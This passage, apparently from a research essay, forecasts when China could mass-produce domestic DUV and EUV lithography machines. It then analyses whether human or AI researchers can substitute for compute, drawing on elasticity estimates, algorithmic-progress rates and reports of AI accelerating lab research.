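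The ranges understate the uncertainty because they reflect only doubt about which dates to compare. In every row, China is assumed to take exactly as long as the industry or ASML did. There has never been a second developer, so nobody knows how much its pace would vary. The next table changes the pace for the rows that start from a similar machine.

| China's pace compared with ASML's | DUV | EUV |
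|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters as fast | 2036–2040 | 2041–2044 |
| The same | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |
| One and a half times as fast | 2030–2032 | 2033–2034 |
| Twice as fast | 2029–2031 | 2031–2032 |

To have EUV in large-scale production by 2030, China would have to move about two and a half times as fast as ASML did. That is hard to believe for a machine that depends on so many suppliers, but one and a half times as fast is believable, given how much China can copy.

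The DUV dates may also be too late because part of the interval they are based on reflects how quickly chipmakers were ready for the machines, as well as how quickly ASML could build them. The interval ends either in 2015, when ASML released the NXT:1980Di, or in 2018, when TSMC began making 7 nm chips, and before then the chip industry was still working its way down to 7 nm. SMIC already has a working 7 nm process and could use a good enough domestic machine in it straight away. EUV is different because ASML's customers were waiting for the machines themselves.

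### What would move the dates

China can avoid some of ASML's mistakes. Its engineers already know that tin works for generating EUV light, and they can draw on decades of published research. Chinese hackers have attacked ASML several times, and a former employee took secrets to China, though ASML said the incident was unlikely to be material to its business. Engineers can also learn from imported DUV machines by taking them apart.

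China's effort also has more funding and stronger demand behind it than ASML's did. The third round of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion and explicitly targets lithography. Chinese suppliers know that the government wants the machines and will pay for them, whereas ASML's suppliers had to decide whether to invest in a product that might not succeed. China's need for AI chips could create demand for more than 100 EUV machines a year.

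Better AI could speed up the work too. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write, and better simulations could replace some experiments. Low and colleagues call this a large source of uncertainty. AI helps least with physical delays, such as the months it takes to make a mirror.

The main reason to expect a slower pace is that Chinese suppliers are weak. Many grew out of universities and have little experience of commercial production, and one missing component can hold up the whole machine. China also needs its own photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Domestic firms have less than 1% of the market for photoresists used with DUV machines and have hardly begun on those for EUV.

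Chinese chipmakers may be less useful partners than TSMC was. If a wafer fails, an inexperienced team may not be able to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step caused the failure. SMIC's low yield at advanced nodes makes this worse, because fewer wafers are good enough to learn from. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring equipment could also leave China without a production line fit for testing an EUV machine.

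Researchers at Tsinghua University hope to replace ASML's kind of light source with a particle accelerator. Their design needs a ring 100 to 150 metres around. It could produce strong EUV light if it worked, but the mirrors, stages and photoresist would still be missing, so the accelerator is unlikely to bring the date forward by much.

Of these factors, chipmakers' willingness to use domestic machines is probably the easiest for Beijing to change. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. Low and colleagues treat the number of machines in real production as the best sign of progress, well ahead of announcements. By that standard, the news about Aishengna is encouraging for China but not yet strong evidence, since its customers were still only planning to test the machines.

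### Other predictions compared

Public predictions about Chinese lithography range from 2028 to the 2040s, but they refer to different milestones.

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel | Fully domestic DUV machines, perhaps 100 a year | By 2030 |
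| Dylan Patel | Working EUV machines, but not many | By 2030 |
| Chinese industry leaders | A trial 7 nm production line with only domestic equipment | By about 2030 |
| Experts cited by Jo | A viable EUV machine | Probably not before 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | DUV at 7 nm in large-scale use | Mid-2030s |
| Low and colleagues | EUV at 5 nm in large-scale use | Late 2030s |

The forecasts for EUV are closer than they appear. If China has working machines in 2030, as Patel expects, and then needs the five to seven years he says ASML took to get from working machines to mass production, it will reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, only about two years earlier than the forecast based on the Shenzhen prototype. The government's 2028 target is for a much easier milestone, and the people working on it already think that date is too early.

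ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. This could mean that China will catch up between 2034 and 2039, or that it will reach commercial 5 nm production with EUV 10 to 15 years after TSMC did in 2020, which would be between 2030 and 2035. The second reading makes ASML's management more optimistic about China than Low and colleagues are. ASML has mixed incentives, because it wants investors to think its lead is safe but governments to think that export controls will create a competitor.

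The Chinese industry leaders are more cautious than the government's EUV target might suggest. Their proposals for the five-year plan ending in 2030 include stable production at 14 nm and only a trial line at 7 nm. Low and colleagues take this to mean large-scale 7 nm production in the early 2030s, towards the early end of their own range. These executives know the equipment well, but they were asking for money and urgent action, so they had some reason to stress how much work remained.

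The main disagreement is about DUV. Patel said that China would "for sure" have fully domestic machines by 2030 and guessed that it would make about 100 a year, though he called the number a shot in the dark. That number may also include simpler machines that do not use immersion. Going from 20 machines in 2027 to 100 in 2030 would require growth of about 70% a year, which is fast but possible for a state-backed company with guaranteed customers. Replacing the Japanese parts in the same three years looks harder. Large-scale use at 7 nm therefore seems more likely to come in the early 2030s than in 2030 or the later 2030s. That timing would become even more likely if SMIC or CXMT put most of Aishengna's 20 planned machines into ordinary production soon after they arrive.

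## Whether researchers, human or AI, can replace computing power

China will probably have to wait until the 2030s for its own EUV machines, and a shortage of ASML's machines may limit everyone else's compute before then. These limits would matter less if better research could make up for missing chips. How far it can depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. The evidence comes from a handful of leading labs and concerns what such a lab could achieve over a few years with the chips it has.

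### Why experiments use most of the compute

Researchers can seldom tell in advance whether a change to a training method will help, so they have to train one model with the change and one without it and compare them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs accounted for 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The other 90% went to training that did not contribute directly to a released model.

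A lab can save compute by testing ideas on small models, but the results don't always hold for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab could run 100,000 tests at the smaller size with the compute needed for one at the larger size, and the idea would look barely worthwhile in all of them. In a real case, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM networks it replaced grows as models get bigger.

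If a lab has to test ideas at close to full size, each experiment needs more compute as its models grow. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, while Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of AI computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year. If a lab's training runs and research compute grew at those rates, the number of full-size experiments it could run would fall by 23% a year. Hiring more researchers would then leave fewer experiments for each of them.

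### One data set, two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labs replace compute with researchers. Their data contain 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, and cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab's algorithms improve faster with more research effort, which combines compute and staff through the constant-elasticity formula. They assume that each lab buys the cheapest mix that yields the effort it wants, so changes in the mix show how the lab responds to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and labs used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 from this shift, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

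They then replace compute in the formula with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

In this made-up example, changing one assumption reverses the answer. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and labs respond by using 100 times as much per researcher. The elasticity is log 100 ÷ log 10, or 2. But if compute is counted in full-size experiments, and the largest models have also grown 100-fold, each researcher has the same number of experiments as before, although each experiment costs ten times as much relative to pay. The elasticity is then zero, because a tenfold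 change in price has not altered the mix.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The version based on raw compute has better data, but allowing for the size of the largest models changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were right.

| Data used | Compute and staff | Frontier experiments and staff |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
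| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results of all these checks as similar. That description fits the last column but overstates the similarity in the middle one, where calculating prices differently lowers the elasticity below 1, the paper's dividing line between substitutes and complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of 1.

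The weakest data are those on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every lab and year. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent nine times as much on research compute as on training that year, though the two sources may define research differently. The level of the ratio does not affect the estimated elasticity, but a change in the ratio over time would. Assuming a constant ratio most weakens the estimate for frontier experiments, because it holds the number of experiments constant, so only staff numbers vary. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

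The staff figures include people in sales and operations, and much of the pay data comes from job adverts and salary websites. Labs could settle some of these questions by publishing their records. Anthropic began doing this in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it allocates its compute. Several years of such figures from several labs would replace the guess about research compute.

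### Where recent progress came from

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, but that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee confirmed that this includes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Our World in Data's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more than nine times as high. But Kaplan says outsiders have usually overestimated the compute used to train Claude, and they may have done the same for Astra.

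Whether algorithms account for most progress depends on how fast they improve, and estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows the factor by which the compute needed to reach the same result falls each year. The last column gives the share of progress that would come from algorithms if training compute grew 4.3-fold a year, with both contributions measured on a logarithmic scale.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Share from algorithms |
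|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times | 22% |
| Pre-training, frontier models | 2.5 times | 39% |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 43% |
| All stages, low estimate | 3.5 times | 46% |
| All stages, middle estimate | 6 times | 55% |
| All stages, high estimate | 10 times | 61% |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | 66–74% |

The middle estimate comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and the catch-up range from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues collect the others. The catch-up figures are weaker evidence about the frontier, because a developer that is catching up can copy methods and train on a stronger model's answers. Kaplan's claim holds only if one of the higher estimates is right or if training runs grew more slowly than average. If Anthropic's training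 compute only doubled each year while algorithms improved sixfold, algorithms would account for 72% of its progress.

Both of Kaplan's statements can be true because the count of operations for a finished model leaves out the experiments behind it. If the 2024 split at OpenAI applied to a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the lab would have used another 9 × 10²⁶ for other training. Better algorithms therefore come partly from compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so in its forecast a slowdown in compute growth slows algorithmic progress too. Keeping the final model small also helps, because the lab can still run experiments at full size.

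Better algorithms can also make more compute usable. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. But they think design contributed mainly by preventing the failures that stop very large training runs, such as unstable calculations or running out of memory. In a statistical comparison, the gain would then appear to come from compute, although researchers made it possible.

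Their largest models took 10¹⁹ operations to train, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and they suspect that big models benefit less from carefully filtered data. If so, their experiment overstates the extent to which better data could make up for a shortage of chips at the frontier.

### What researchers' pay shows

Whitfill and Wu's data end before the hiring contests of 2025, in which Meta offered some researchers very high pay. By comparison, a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, enough to rent about 17 H100s for a year at April 2026 prices. So people with rare experience look scarcer than research staff in general. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading labs' total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, which would have been hard if capable people were the main shortage. That growth is weaker evidence about the worldwide supply,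 because the labs could recruit from universities and other companies.

A researcher is worth more to a lab that has more compute, so pay can be very high even if talent is not the binding bottleneck. Someone who makes $1 billion of compute 2% more productive adds $20 million of value. With $10 billion of compute, the same skill adds $200 million, even if researchers are no scarcer. We would therefore expect high pay for top researchers if talent and compute were complements. A lab may also be paying for what a recruit knows about a rival's methods, and transferring that knowledge adds nothing to the world's total.

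How labs divide their spending is a broader guide to an input's value than the pay of a few stars. If a lab spends its money well, 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. On that figure, 1% more research staff would raise effort by about a third of a percent, and compute would account for most of the remaining two-thirds. Compute was probably worth more than its budget share suggests in the spring of 2026, when labs could not buy all they wanted at the market price.

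Meta's disappointing results since its hiring campaign also suggest that it lacked more than talent, though a team of top researchers may need good management as much as compute.

### More AI labour, the same chips

AI systems are quickly adding to the supply of research labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

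The next table shows how much research effort would rise if compute stayed fixed. It gives labour and compute equal weight.

| Elasticity | Four times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3 times | 35 times | unlimited |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | unlimited |
| 0.89 | 1.9 times | 7 times | about 270 times |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |

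Whitfill and Wu treat 1 as the critical value because compute caps research effort at any lower elasticity. Below 1, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could cause runaway progress only if each advance made the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused it too. But at 0.89 the cap is too high to matter for years, while at 0.1 it takes effect almost immediately. Planning for the next few years therefore depends mainly on whether the elasticity is near 1 or near zero.

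Extra labour makes each additional chip more valuable in every row of the table. With an elasticity of 1, four times the labour doubles what another chip adds. AI researchers also run on chips, which are then unavailable for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

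METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI, according to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli argues that the figure falls below half after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic would have bought to keep its faster researchers supplied. In the formula he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so quadrupling labour alone speeds up progress 2.1-fold, while quadrupling both labour and compute speeds it up fourfold.

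The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much. The threshold applies only if AI, rather than growth in compute, caused the change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Tadepalli's argument makes that harder to establish. But Anthropic would have had less use for the extra compute without AI researchers, so dividing the credit between AI and compute is partly arbitrary. Outsiders also have little evidence to judge by, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

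OpenAI's data also point to an acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so more or better code in the training data could explain part of the change. The trend alone does not separate the effect of AI researchers from that of extra compute.

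### Whether AI research can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The loop could weaken if AI cannot do the parts of research that need human judgement, or if a lab runs short of compute for experiments or for running AI researchers. A lack of data or training compute could also stop better algorithms from producing more capable models.

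Better AI can speed up the research that improves it, and this loop could keep progress accelerating with no additional people or chips. In past data, research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort has about doubled efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research effort, which requires each point to increase effort by about 15%.

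Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold gain staff reported were accurate, it would be only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. Their calculation relies on staff estimates and on research inputs from before labs used coding agents heavily, so it is a rough guide at best.

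A loop can also accelerate briefly and then stall if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed for training. Making one of them ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, but making that process infinitely efficient cuts the total by only 50%.

The size of training runs may be another limit. If new algorithms help only in larger training runs, a lab with a fixed stock of chips will eventually run out of gains it can use. Davidson accepts this but guesses that the effect is small, because labs probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. At 4.3-fold growth a year, training runs grow by only about 44% in three months, so most of a gain measured over that period would not depend on larger runs.

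*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does with each unit of compute. Unless capability improves, the tasks left to humans slow down the rest of the research. If capability improves but efficiency does not, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Large numbers of weak AI researchers do not make up for a lack of capability, just as no number of first-year students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

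For runaway progress, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough that each doubling of research input produces more than enough improvement to double it again, which means a score above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency. Both scores exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the estimates' inputs, and efficiency has the lower score in 80%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of runaway progress, since it reflects the ranges he chose for uncertain data.

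The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training. It therefore cannot capture the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, and the odds may be worse than in the simulations. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than the best humans at choosing what to research, which would improve the odds.

### Better judgement and cheaper experiments

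Good judgement can replace compute directly. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement and better choices raise that to two in ten, a lab needs half as many experiments for the same progress.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 chose a better next step than the person 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model in November 2025. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models chose a better step only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the choices, which is a further reason for caution. Claude could probably help a lab avoid some wasted experiments, but these results are not evidence that it could yet replace a good researcher's judgement.

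In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two people closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour, compared with about $175 an hour for a researcher on $350,000 a year. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' small-scale method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, so the lab would still have needed large experiments to find one that worked in its products.

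AI can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. On a standard exercise, Claude made a small training program run about 52 times as fast in April 2026, up from three times in May 2025. Anthropic warns against reading this as the speedup for a real training run, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Real training code has much less room for improvement. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut a language model's training time by 1% in 2025. Later systems could do better, but code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

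### Whether AI eases organisational limits

AI agents already do some of the work that ties up a lab's experienced staff. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

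Moving a lab's software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's involves similar work, since engineers have to rewrite code, run it, time it and check that the results still match. AI agents should therefore reduce the engineering work needed to switch chips, which would help Chinese labs in particular. This is an inference from related tasks, and it does not show that agents could have made DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips succeed. Better software also would not increase the supply of Ascend chips or the memory on each one.

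Faster work creates organisational problems. At Anthropic, people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and staff came up with far more projects than the company could pursue. Anthropic suggests that finding and removing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill an organisation has. If so, cheap AI labour would make a lab's organisational capacity more valuable, just as it makes compute more valuable. But Anthropic's experience is with software, so it is a poor guide to fabs and lithography suppliers, where much of the delay comes from constructing buildings, making parts and training technicians.
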